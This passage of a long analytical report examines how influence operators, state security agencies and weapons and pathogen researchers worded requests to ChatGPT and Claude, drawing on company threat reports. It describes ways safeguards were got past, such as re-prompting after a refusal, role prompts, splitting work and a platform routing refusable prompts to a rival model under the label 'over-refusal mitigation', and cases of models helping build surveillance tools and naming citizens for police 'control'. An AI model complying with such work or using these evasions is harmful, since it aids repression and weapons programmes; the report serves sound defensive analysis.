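Anthropic doesn't reproduce this negotiation, so we can't see how many attempts it took or how much the operator had to give up. But if a model's response identifies the objectionable phrase, the operator learns what to change. Withholding that explanation would make it harder for honest people to fix badly worded requests. The more serious problem is that software for running fake accounts works just as well if nobody calls it a psychological operation. The operators already presented their platform as a defense against disinformation,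 and they probably had plenty of other respectable terms for it.

Some refusals may have kept users from getting what they asked for. ChatGPT declined to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, the Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li," and OpenAI does not report a successful second attempt. Refusals did not always stop the wider operation, though. ChatGPT refused to help another Chinese user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the user apparently went ahead without it.

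Most of the refusals in these cases protected a person named in the request. Neither company reports a refusal of the bulk orders from Kenya, Bangladesh or Fish Food. One likely reason is that harm to a particular person is easy for a model to recognize, while the harm from 50 fake tweets is spread thinly among everyone who reads them. But naming a target did not reliably lead to a refusal. The Malaysian operators still generated allegations against named people that Claude's own research could not corroborate.

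### Internal reports and article pitches

In October 2026, OpenAI described "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America that appears to have controlled a research platform called the Social Research Center through a fake persona named Mia Clark. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content, so someone looking only for requests to write propaganda would have missed most of what they did with ChatGPT.

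The center recruited researchers in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published seems to have been their own work. The operators used ChatGPT for some of the fakes, including forged "leaks" and audio scripts (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Some of this material appeared on the internet, and some of the claims got enough attention that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

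OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. It was the first Category 5 operation the company had disrupted. Anthropic put the Kenyan tweets in Category 1. These are only two cases, but the amount of propaganda an operator requests seems to be a poor guide to the operation's importance.

"Bogus Bylines," the Iranian operation in the same report, used seven fake journalist identities to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Its operators asked ChatGPT to improve long articles, prepare pitches to editors and draft internal reports. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under these names at roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also requested batches of comments in English and Persian, but the comments attracted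 little attention.

Freelance journalists send pitches every week, and many use a chatbot to tidy up their English. The only objectionable part of one of these pitches might have been the author's name, which a model helping with it had no way to check.

Internal reports can expose an operation. WGBH (2025) reported on an earlier case, "Sneer Review," in which operators used ChatGPT to write a performance review detailing how they had set up and run the operation. The activity OpenAI saw on social media closely matched the procedures in the review.

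Some requests also reveal an operation's instructions to staff or its sales material. In "Trolling Stone," a campaign to defend an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, a user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions from elsewhere in the network. The instructions required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. The main Fish Food user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. The proposal's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

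Operators usually ask the model to edit or translate this paperwork, as scam networks do with their office work. Unlike the tweets, which have to conceal the operation, the paperwork has to explain it, because a manager needs to read about the fake accounts before approving a budget for them.

### How far this is from marketing and news work

In several cases, the operators really were marketers. LKM was an advertising agency, and the Kenyan operator had retail clients. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that seemed consistent with the work of a marketing company. These operators' requests probably sounded like marketing because that was how they worked, so the marketing language may not have been a disguise.

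Some of the news work was equally routine. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet had Claude write broadcast tickers, screen captions, voiceover scripts and short headlines, which every television newsroom needs. Anthropic objected to the wider effort, in which Russian claims passed through a chain of outlets until they seemed independently confirmed.

Requests to a model may reveal little of a deception, as with the fake research institute that OpenAI exposed in August 2026. The operators mainly asked ChatGPT for posts promoting the institute's articles, a request any think tank might make. The fraud was on the website, where 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled had been copied from elsewhere. One of the supposed experts did not know the site was using her name until Fortune (2026) contacted her.

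Quantities, character limits and JSON are therefore almost useless for judging whether a request is legitimate. An honest campaign might want 50 sample tweets for volunteers to choose from and post under their own names. In some prompts, Trolling Stone even asked for content that would meet Meta's guidelines, as a conscientious advertiser would.

Three instructions are harder to explain innocently: to make a coordinated campaign look spontaneous, to remove a source so that copied material seems independent, and to present unverified claims as confirmed. All three would have the model mislead readers about something they would want to know. Even these instructions don't reliably distinguish political campaigns from commercial ones, since the Kenyan operator also asked the model to make campaigns for shops look spontaneous.

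The retail version of the Kenyan template is therefore a poor benign twin for the political one, despite nearly the same wording, because it replaces political deception with deceptive advertising. A better twin would keep the 50 posts, the hashtags and the character counts but have the brand publish the posts from its own account.

A model could write the posts and decline only the request to disguise where they came from. Honest campaigners could then still get help, especially those too small to employ a copywriter. But this would do little to stop an operator who learned to leave that request out, because 50 short, chatty tweets can pass for spontaneous comments even if the prompt doesn't ask for that. The remaining evidence is the pattern across sessions, such as repeated batches of 50 with the same hashtags and talking points. After banning the Kenyan account, Anthropic built its new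 detection around the operation's behavior.

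## Security agencies: status reports, analyst roles and a refused plan

People working for security agencies often tell a model openly what they are doing, in the terms they would use with a colleague. A ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement wrote about "cyber special operations," covert campaigns to silence the government's critics at home and abroad. Others told Claude that it was an analyst serving the Chinese state. Unlike the hackers who claimed to be testers, these operators mostly didn't pretend to have a harmless purpose, and the models still did much of their work.

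### A plan for Japan, then a status report

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user already had six elements in mind. Two were to post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi and to attack her stance on immigration, partly by posing as foreign residents and sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts. The other four dealt with the cost of living, Takaichi's alleged far-right leanings, US tariffs and positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

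ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. OpenAI doesn't report any attempt to reword the request or to ask for parts of it separately. The user went quiet, then at the end of October asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign. The report covered five of the six elements, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operation had launched a set of hashtags. OpenAI found one of these hashtags on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October onward, so the status report was probably at least partly true.

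The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* reports that the group likely prepared it with a different model. The user's own reports mention locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which a ban from OpenAI does not affect.

The user already had a plan and wanted help improving it, so the refusal withheld only that help. It may still have hindered the operation. The first version of the hashtag was in slightly unidiomatic Japanese, which ChatGPT could probably have fixed in seconds, and a more natural version appeared only in November. Hardly anyone saw the posts with either version, though. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

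### Polishing the record

This user asked for a little help with planning, but mainly for edits to periodic status reports, which were much like the internal reports that the Dark Clark operators wrote with ChatGPT. Across the reports, the user mentioned more than 100 tactics. According to one report, operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of a living dissident, Jie Lijian. Another described operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. A third put the number of operators in the user's province at 300.

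OpenAI could not verify all of this, but some of it matched what investigators found online or what journalists had already reported. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, calling the effort "industrialized." OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter published with the threat report, says the activity seemed to be part of "routine state security practice." That would help explain the user's candor, since the user would have been writing for superiors who already knew about the work.

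OpenAI mentions no refusal to edit these reports. This may be because they describe things that had already happened, whereas help with the Takaichi plan would have helped make something happen. Correcting the grammar in a report about Jie Lijian doesn't repeat the harm done to him. But such reports also pass on tactics. In one, the user quoted a security official on an attempt to get a post or account taken down using forged documents from a US county court. The official noted that operators had not completed the attempt but that it showed potential.

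Other people, such as a journalist with a leaked copy or a dissident named in the report, might paste in the same text, but they would probably ask for a translation or a summary. Someone who asks for better prose is more likely to be the person who has to hand the report in. This is a weak clue, but it comes from the instruction itself, whereas the instructions in the scammers' translation requests revealed little about who was asking.

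### Telling the model whom it works for

In two of the surveillance operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, the operators wrote prompts telling Claude to act as an analyst for the Chinese government. The operator of GTG-14022 told it to act as a "senior emergency public opinion analyst". In GTG-14021, a local state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI that included a prompt giving Claude the role of intelligence analyst.

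A role given to the model can imply a claim about the user without stating it directly, as a cover story would. When the operators of GTG-1002 told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm, they implied that they worked there too. The expert personas that hackers gave Gemini implied much less about the user.

In the Chinese cases, the role was close to the truth. The bureau was part of the state's security apparatus. Anthropic believes, with medium confidence, that GTG-14022 was the work of a contractor with government clients, so "serving the government" was accurate enough there too. Verifying the role would be a reason for more caution, since it would show that the user was a security service or its supplier. Safeguards such as identity checks might expose a fake penetration tester, but they don't stop someone who is telling the truth about a prohibited purpose.

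Roles also set the style and point of view of the output. GTG-14022's operator had Claude change "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and put scare quotes around phrases such as "human rights violations." In GTG-14020, a single operator used Claude to do the work of a team of analysts on religious groups. The operator told Claude to adopt "China's standpoint" and to call Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, an "evil cult." The operators needed documents that officials would accept, and these instructions were a quick way to get them. The roles may also have made refusals less likely, but Anthropic doesn't report how Claude responded to the same requests without the roles.

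The state security bureau used Claude to produce its manual, so Claude may have written some of the role prompt. If so, anyone in the bureau who followed the manual would have been pasting in some wording generated by an AI model.

Honest users also have reasons to assign this role. A scholar of Chinese politics might ask how a state analyst would read a foreign newspaper article, and a diplomat might ask the same before issuing a statement. Refusing the role outright would stop them too. But their requests would rarely include a list of private individuals or ask what the police should do with those people.

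### One refusal, then ten names

GTG-14021 is Anthropic's label for three linked operations by a municipal cyber police unit, a police academy student and the state security bureau. The police unit used Claude Code with its own saved skills to collect online posts, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors.

Anthropic reports only one refusal in these three operations. Claude declined to process the material and write a weekly report on "stability maintenance," the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control." The guidance grouped them by what the authorities should do, such as stopping them from petitioning, summoning them for a coercive "talk" or closely monitoring their movements and communications.

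Anthropic says only that the operator was able to "re-prompt" Claude. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a Chinese-language guide to the surveillance cases, says that the operator asked again in different words. That is plausible, but the operator could also have repeated the request, added an explanation or started a new conversation. A researcher trying to reproduce the failure would have to test all of these.

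The second attempt doesn't seem to have produced anything milder. A weekly report might only have counted incidents, whereas the guidance specified whom the police should pursue. In some of the influence operations, a refusal at least forced the operator to drop an inflammatory phrase, but here it may only have increased the number of prompts.

Anthropic says that in another of the three cases Claude "complied across many sessions without intervention," but doesn't say which. The state security bureau did get Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad. It also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey, as someone hoping to attend would. Anthropic considered this the most serious of the three cases because the bureau appeared to be scouting locations ahead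 of an operation, though the report doesn't show that anyone attacked the people who went.

### Why candor did not always lead to a refusal

Operators can state their purpose honestly without making it clear to an outsider. "Public opinion monitoring," "situational awareness" and "key persons" are their real working terms, but a press office also monitors public opinion. The accounts in OpenAI's "Tech and Tariffs" case asked for "public opinion risk assessments" on protests, petitioning, school bullying and crowd movements in Shanghai. OpenAI recognized this as the vocabulary of China's public security system, but a reader who doesn't know that system could take it for the language of any city government.

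Unfamiliarity with the terms can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude refused a report that was explicitly about "stability maintenance," and large models are trained on plenty of text about Chinese politics.

The nature of the tasks probably mattered more. GTG-14022's automated system took in 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. Claude scored each one for political sensitivity, rewrote it according to the terminology rules and put it into a briefing template. The articles were public, and embassies and large companies commission press summaries all the time. The harm is easier to see in the finished briefings, some of which recommended enforcement actions that only a state could carry out.

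The operator's templates in GTG-14020 also contained an incriminating detail, a field for each target's 抓手 (literally "grab handle"), meaning something officials could use as leverage over the person. The targets ranged from Catholic cardinals to private citizens. Without that field and the one for scandals, parts of a dossier might have looked like a journalist's background notes for an interview. One user in the operation disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Anthropic mentions no refusal.

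A statement of purpose may also have less effect in a role prompt above a routine task than when it is the request itself. The Takaichi request was to design a covert campaign, so ChatGPT could hardly assess it without considering the purpose. For the daily briefings, the task was to write summaries, and the purpose was stated in the role prompt. This explanation would account for both results, but no published experiment has tested it on these cases.

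Some operators hid their location but typed the official name of their work into the chat. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so the "Tech and Tariffs" users connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Two of the three operations in GTG-14021 shared a commercial VPN connection. These operators may have thought that nobody would read what they typed, or that there was nothing in it to be ashamed of.

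Official terms are also easy to search for, so the published cases probably exaggerate how common such candor is.

### Refusing the analysis and building the tools

The case of GTG-34007, two Iranian units, shows the clearest split between what a model refused and what it did. Claude gave the units surveillance software but, according to Anthropic, refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda. The units used 16 Claude accounts, and one claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year.

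One unit, based in Qom, used Claude for its software engineering. Besides the fake prayer-times extension, it built a tool for identifying the people behind messaging accounts, another for finding the owner of a phone number and a bot for filing mass complaints on Telegram. The other unit gave Claude source code from "Arman," the surveillance case-management system that both units supplied with data, and used Claude to build a web interface for it. A person's file in Arman contained their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labeled "action."

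A request to profile a named dissident identifies who could be harmed, but a request for a web interface mentions only fields and buttons, because users enter the names later. Courts, hospitals and charities need case-management systems, and many of those systems hold ID numbers or criminal records. A field for beliefs is rarer, although a hospital might record a patient's religion for the chaplain. If the source code included fields with those labels, Claude had some evidence of the system's purpose, but no single label would have been conclusive.

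Some of the tools the Qom unit built are much harder to explain as ordinary office software, including a phishing page to collect national ID details. Anthropic doesn't say how the unit described the page to Claude, or how many software requests Claude refused.

Some analysis also got through, so the line between analysis and tools wasn't clean on that side either. One unit's analysis of social connections across 155,216 tweets named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. For the people behind those accounts, the result was much the same as being profiled. The request may have got through because it described a dataset and a statistical method, and the names appeared in the output. Claude refused analysis when the operator called it profiling, so it would be too generous to say that it refused analysis in general.

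Tools matter more than individual reports because a finished tool can produce reports for years. In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards. One part of it writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that part, a change that might amount to switching off one setting in the code. The platform writes its dossiers with models running on local machines, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's development work but not the surveillance.

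In October 2025 OpenAI described a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model," a title that made the ethnic targeting explicit. The system would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people whom the authorities classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. The user wanted only a general proposal, not working software, and OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT wrote it.

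The same report shows how difficult it can be to tell a refusal from a failure. One user asked ChatGPT to find out who was funding an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which didn't include the answers. It may have withheld the answers or may not have had them. An agent with access to leaked databases might have answered both questions.

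Claude also refused only part of the work in GTG-14010, an operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. It declined several requests for help with covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale. But it drafted recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic, translated replies as they came in and played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked whether the deception was convincing. It also helped profile people who might be easy to recruit because of money trouble or separation from their families. The operator spoke no Arabic and could not have kept up the conversations without Claude or a human translator.

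Searching for repressive language will miss much of this misuse, because official wording is bland and software requests often contain no names. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) of Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats to civil society, suggest looking for combinations of tasks instead. According to the summary of their advice in *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應*, companies should flag accounts that monitor a community, locate its members, look for their vulnerabilities and infer their politics.

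An aid agency might do the first three tasks to find refugees who need help, but it would seldom need to sort them by political loyalty. Checking for all four together would have suited the GTG-14010 case quite well. It would be less effective against an organization that divides the work among many accounts, as a malware developer does, or one that has a model build the software and then runs all four tasks on its own machines.

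## Weapons and pathogen research presented as ordinary engineering and science

In the weapons and biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, skilled people asked Claude for help with the normal work of their professions, such as code, proposals, grant applications and data analysis. Anthropic paraphrases nearly all of these requests. Engineers and biologists write in terms that thousands of honest colleagues also use, so a knowledgeable reader has less to notice in their requests than in the security agencies' official vocabulary.

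### Rocket software, a naval proposal and purchase orders

A cell in northern Yemen (GTG-87001) used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance software for a rocket and missiles. Anthropic does not name an organization, but Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, thinks the context points to the Iran-backed Houthi militia. The cell ran several instances of Claude at once. One wrote code, another did research, and a third reviewed the first one's code.

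The engineers hid their goals and the products the software was for, and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic doesn't say whether they left the purpose out or invented a civilian one. A false purpose might conflict with the code, but if they gave none, there was no stated purpose to check against it. Many honest programmers also never explain what their code is for.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests, and the company gives no numbers. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. That request was probably harder to disguise than the earlier ones because the engineers had to describe the failure, though a university rocket club might ask something similar after a bad launch. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

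A user in China (GTG-17001) did use a cover story, posing as a manufacturer in the US defense industry while using Claude to write a naval weapons specification, a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a comparison with American systems. The story might have explained the interest in American systems, but the specification and proposal were in Chinese, and Anthropic believes the user was preparing them for the Chinese navy. Even if the story had been true, the work might not have been acceptable, because Anthropic's usage policy prohibits weapons design and development. Anthropic doesn't report how Claude responded to the claim.

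After each draft of the proposal, the user had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next version, as a doctoral student might when preparing for a thesis defense.

The Russian procurement manager (GTG-27006), who said they worked at a Moscow design bureau, wanted help obtaining goods rather than designing them. Claude helped them look up suppliers, write tender documents and draft emails in English, Chinese and Russian asking for quotes. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

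The emails disguised the customer by presenting the buyer as someone in foreign outreach at an unnamed research organization, yet they specified delivery to Russia. For one order, the manager claimed the customer would use the goods in civilian biomedical work.

The manager also used Claude to write briefings for their director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, a purpose disguised in the emails to suppliers. The influence operations followed a similar pattern, with internal reports that revealed what the tweets concealed.

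### What the biologists asked for

Anthropic describes five biology cases but withholds the countries, the institutions and many of the scientific details. It says the people involved were working scientists, and it does not accuse them of intending harm.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, which can contribute to vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The subject and the institution together led Anthropic to investigate further.

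In the second case, a researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, asking for help planning studies, analyzing data and editing. In the third, someone took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. Claude even supplied the central hypothesis and the statistical plans.

The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher used Claude to catalog compounds from animal venoms and then design new ones. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs. The other researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research program and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude.

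### What the classifiers blocked and let through

Anthropic's classifiers blocked every exchange connected to the original chikungunya request. They also kept the bird flu researcher away from its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. Anthropic calls the help "primarily clerical," but it included generating ideas for studies and designing them.

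The orthopoxvirus application got through on a much stronger model, Opus 5. Anthropic explains that the research was dual use and explicitly focused on weakening the virus. The toxin work also went ahead largely unimpeded, and Anthropic says it designed the classifier to work this way. The classifier is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

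The classifiers therefore seem to have sorted requests mainly by subject. This can work without judging the user's honesty, but it will also block a vaccine researcher who asks about a restricted subject and miss a dangerous project on an unrestricted one.

### Vague reports and milder labels

Some of the users' wording choices are visible even in paraphrase. The researcher who wrote the quarterly reports told Claude to keep its descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins "deliberately low fidelity." This was presumably to keep details from the reports' readers rather than from Claude, because Anthropic says the researcher inadvertently disclosed secrets to Claude. The instruction is evidence that somebody wanted to keep a secret, but not necessarily about a weapons program. A scientist might also be vague to protect unpublished results or a patent, or because a government program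 requires secrecy.

The chikungunya researchers continued their work after the first bans, and Claude helped edit new documents that described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function rather than a gain. Anthropic doesn't say whether this wording was a disguise. It may have been accurate, since biologists often disable part of an organism to learn what that part does. The orthopoxvirus application also emphasized weakening, and it wasn't blocked either. Anthropic doesn't report comparing responses to the same project described both ways, which would be necessary to tell whether the wording or the underlying science made the difference.

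Software developers supplied another milder label. The chikungunya request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers knew that Claude's refusals annoyed these customers, so they built a way to send sensitive prompts to a competitor's model. They later added a test that failed if any prompt Claude would normally refuse reached Claude.

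Claude wrote much of this later code. The developers had described the job to it as "over-refusal mitigation." Models do sometimes refuse too much, and an honest company might have a second model answer when the first one declines. The label made bypassing a safeguard sound like fixing a defect. The code moved prompts from one model to another, so the developers didn't need to ask Claude a biology question.

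### Anthropic's argument about intent

Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated actors, because people who announce a plan to hurt others are easy to stop. A more capable actor knows that AI companies are watching and can ask for the same help in the language of public health or drug discovery. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that nobody asks for a weapon "in a comic book kind of way".

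Anthropic adds that some scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Such a researcher could describe a project honestly and still mislead a model. This is the best part of the argument, because even perfect lie detection would not catch such a request.

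Anthropic therefore concludes that a classifier can't both allow the benefits of dual-use biology and prevent the harm. It says the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-access programs, which check who users are and where they work. It also wants to keep records of what these users ask so investigators can look for misuse across many conversations.

Many of the requests in the five cases look like those of ordinary scientists. But the cases can't prove that wording never separates harmful work from beneficial work. To test that, researchers would need to see whether a reader could tell apart prompts from projects already known to be harmful or beneficial. Anthropic doesn't know whether the work in its five cases was harmful or beneficial, even though its investigators had context that a model in a single conversation lacks, such as institutional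 affiliations and account records.

None of the five cases involved an openly malicious user, so they don't test the link between candor and lack of skill either. The weapons cases suggest the link is weak. The Russian procurement manager ran a fairly elaborate scheme across several countries and wrote plainly about evading trade controls. Another user (GTG-17003) identified themselves as a defense intelligence writer and had Claude draft briefings on foreign weapons for senior Chinese officials. Anthropic judged that user's methods to be professional.

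If capable weapons developers sound like honest scientists, then sounding like one doesn't prove innocence, but it isn't a warning sign either. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the activity was chosen for its suspicious connections.

### How biosecurity researchers replied

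Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, about the cases. Koblentz pointed out that all the pathogens Anthropic discussed circulate naturally and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement does not imply a weapons program either, since the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge the purpose of the research, Koblentz would want to know about the researcher's publications, the institution, the funding and whether the country has an active weapons program.

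Most of that information would not appear in a request to edit a paragraph. Koblentz's reply therefore supports Anthropic's claim that wording is not enough, but he gives less weight to the contextual signs that worried Anthropic.

The scientists evaded access controls with relays, disguised locations and throwaway email addresses. Anthropic treats this as part of the warning pattern. Koblentz said it could indicate secrecy but could also come from scientists who want the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting around geographic blocks.

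Anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude, even to fix a spreadsheet. An investigator could infer more from the evasion if scientists there had a lawful way to get access but chose a covert one.

Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions, and in the naval case it cited both those rules and its ban on weapons work. The toxin bans are therefore not evidence that Anthropic found a harmful purpose, and counting every banned biology account as an example of malicious use would mislabel at least some of them.

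Other experts found the cases more alarming. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that they showed "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, a stronger claim than Anthropic makes. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who also reviewed the report, said more cautiously that bad actors could use seemingly legitimate research as cover.

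Some retellings also make the requests sound worse than Anthropic's account does. Anthropic says the bird flu research focused on how the virus adapts to mammals, but Gounder summarizes it as a scientist's attempt to make a strain better at spreading between people. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes the 35 research efforts as involving potentially concerning activity and omits that most were ordinary civilian science. A researcher who reconstructed test requests from news coverage could easily make them sound more sinister than what the scientists typed.

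### What access checks cost, and whom they miss

Restrictions on biology affect far more people than the few whom Anthropic investigates. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic had concluded that the model could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. In the company's tests, an August 2026 update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

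The weaker model was Opus 5, which had drafted the orthopoxvirus application in about an hour. Anthropic says Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could. Still, diverting requests to Opus 5 limits the quality of the help more than the subjects users can get help with.

The restrictions also affect honest researchers. Interviews for the *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, suggested that model safeguards often restrict benevolent use. In *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, one user asks whether a model could deduce a good intention, which it can't do if Anthropic is right about wording.

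Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to models with looser restrictions on biology. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company is also working with the US government on access to its Mythos-class models for the life sciences, and had enrolled the first participants by late August 2026. Applicants have to prove who they are before the wording of their requests matters much, as with the verified access that companies offer security testers.

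That should help an established laboratory in a supported country, but not an honest virologist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Weber wants some researchers kept out, and told Volz that the United States must deny these models to Russian, Chinese and North Korean researchers because those countries continue to develop biological weapons. This policy is meant to keep the models away from weapons programs without anyone having to judge an individual scientist's intentions, but some harmless research will lose access as a result.

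Identity checks also work poorly in the Biopreparat example, because a researcher in such a program could have a real job, a good publication record and a sincere belief that the work was defensive. A check would catch this person only if the reviewers knew something about the institution that the person did not. Records of requests might help, but the bird flu researcher was also at a credible institution, and Anthropic could not determine that researcher's intent from thousands of messages.

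An account's history can also mislead. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for armed drones (GTG-27005). Eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who looked at just one of those eight would have seen no sign of the drone project.

Resellers make the checks harder to apply because many people can share one account. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The operator of the scientists' platform returned within days of the May bans, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through services that don't retain their data, so Anthropic's proposed records would be missing for those conversations.

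Users can also switch to a company with looser rules, as the platform's developers arranged for their customers. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not name the rival model or say whether it answered. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases but noted that its efforts were voluntary. No US policy requires companies to evaluate their models for biological risks. Inglesby told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know that the most powerful models are reviewed for such national security risks.

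## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven groups of cases differ most in whom the operators tried to deceive. Scammers and propagandists deceived the readers of the finished text, and mostly told the model what they wanted. Hackers more often deceived the model. Staff at security agencies tended to describe their work to the model truthfully. The weapons engineers hid or left out their purpose, while the biologists described theirs as ordinary science, which it may have been.

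The table shows the usual pattern in each group. Most groups include exceptions.

| Harm area | Usual form of request | Cover story given to the model | After a refusal | Where the revealing evidence lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | Plain requests for translation, replies in a certain voice and office work | None reported | No refusals reported | Messages pasted over a whole conversation; tips from outside |
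| Hacking with Gemini | Plain technical questions, some with a pretext | Contest player, student or security researcher | Copied jailbreaks failed; a contest story worked | Outside information about known groups; sometimes the order of messages in a conversation |
| Break-ins run through Claude | Broad goals and standing instructions for an agent | Authorized tester in the 2025 and Mexican cases | The Mexican operator kept asking and put a playbook in a file | Standing instructions; hours of agent activity |
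| Malware | Single components and bug fixes | None reported | Requests for smaller parts | Pasted code; linked accounts |
| Influence operations | Batches of text in a fixed format | Rare | Milder labels or a different framing | Linked accounts and published posts; sometimes one blunt instruction |
| Security agencies | Reports, summaries and software | Rare; the roles given to the model were close to the truth | One operator prompted again and succeeded; another went ahead without the model | Often one message or the standing instructions |
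| Weapons and pathogen research | Ordinary engineering and scientific writing | A US manufacturer in one case | Use of weaker or competing models | The whole conversation, plus affiliations and account records |

The effects of harm area and company are hard to separate. Only Google reports the Gemini cases, and only Anthropic reports the weapons and pathogen cases, so those rows may partly reflect one company's safeguards or its investigators' interests. Hacking allows a rough check because all three companies cover it. Google and Anthropic describe hackers who lied to the model about themselves, but OpenAI describes none in its malware cases. The hackers may have behaved differently, or OpenAI may not have thought their lies worth reporting.

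### Four ways of asking

The four styles are plain requests, cover stories, splitting, and templated or automated requests. They describe requests rather than people, because one operator may use several in a day.

All three companies report plain requests, as Microsoft did in 2024. Some of these requests reveal a harmful purpose, while others, such as a scammer's request for a translation, do not. A user in the "Sneer Review" influence operation told ChatGPT that they worked for China's Propaganda Department, a claim OpenAI could not verify. Such a statement gives a model much more evidence about the user's purpose, so a tally of plain requests should count the two kinds separately.

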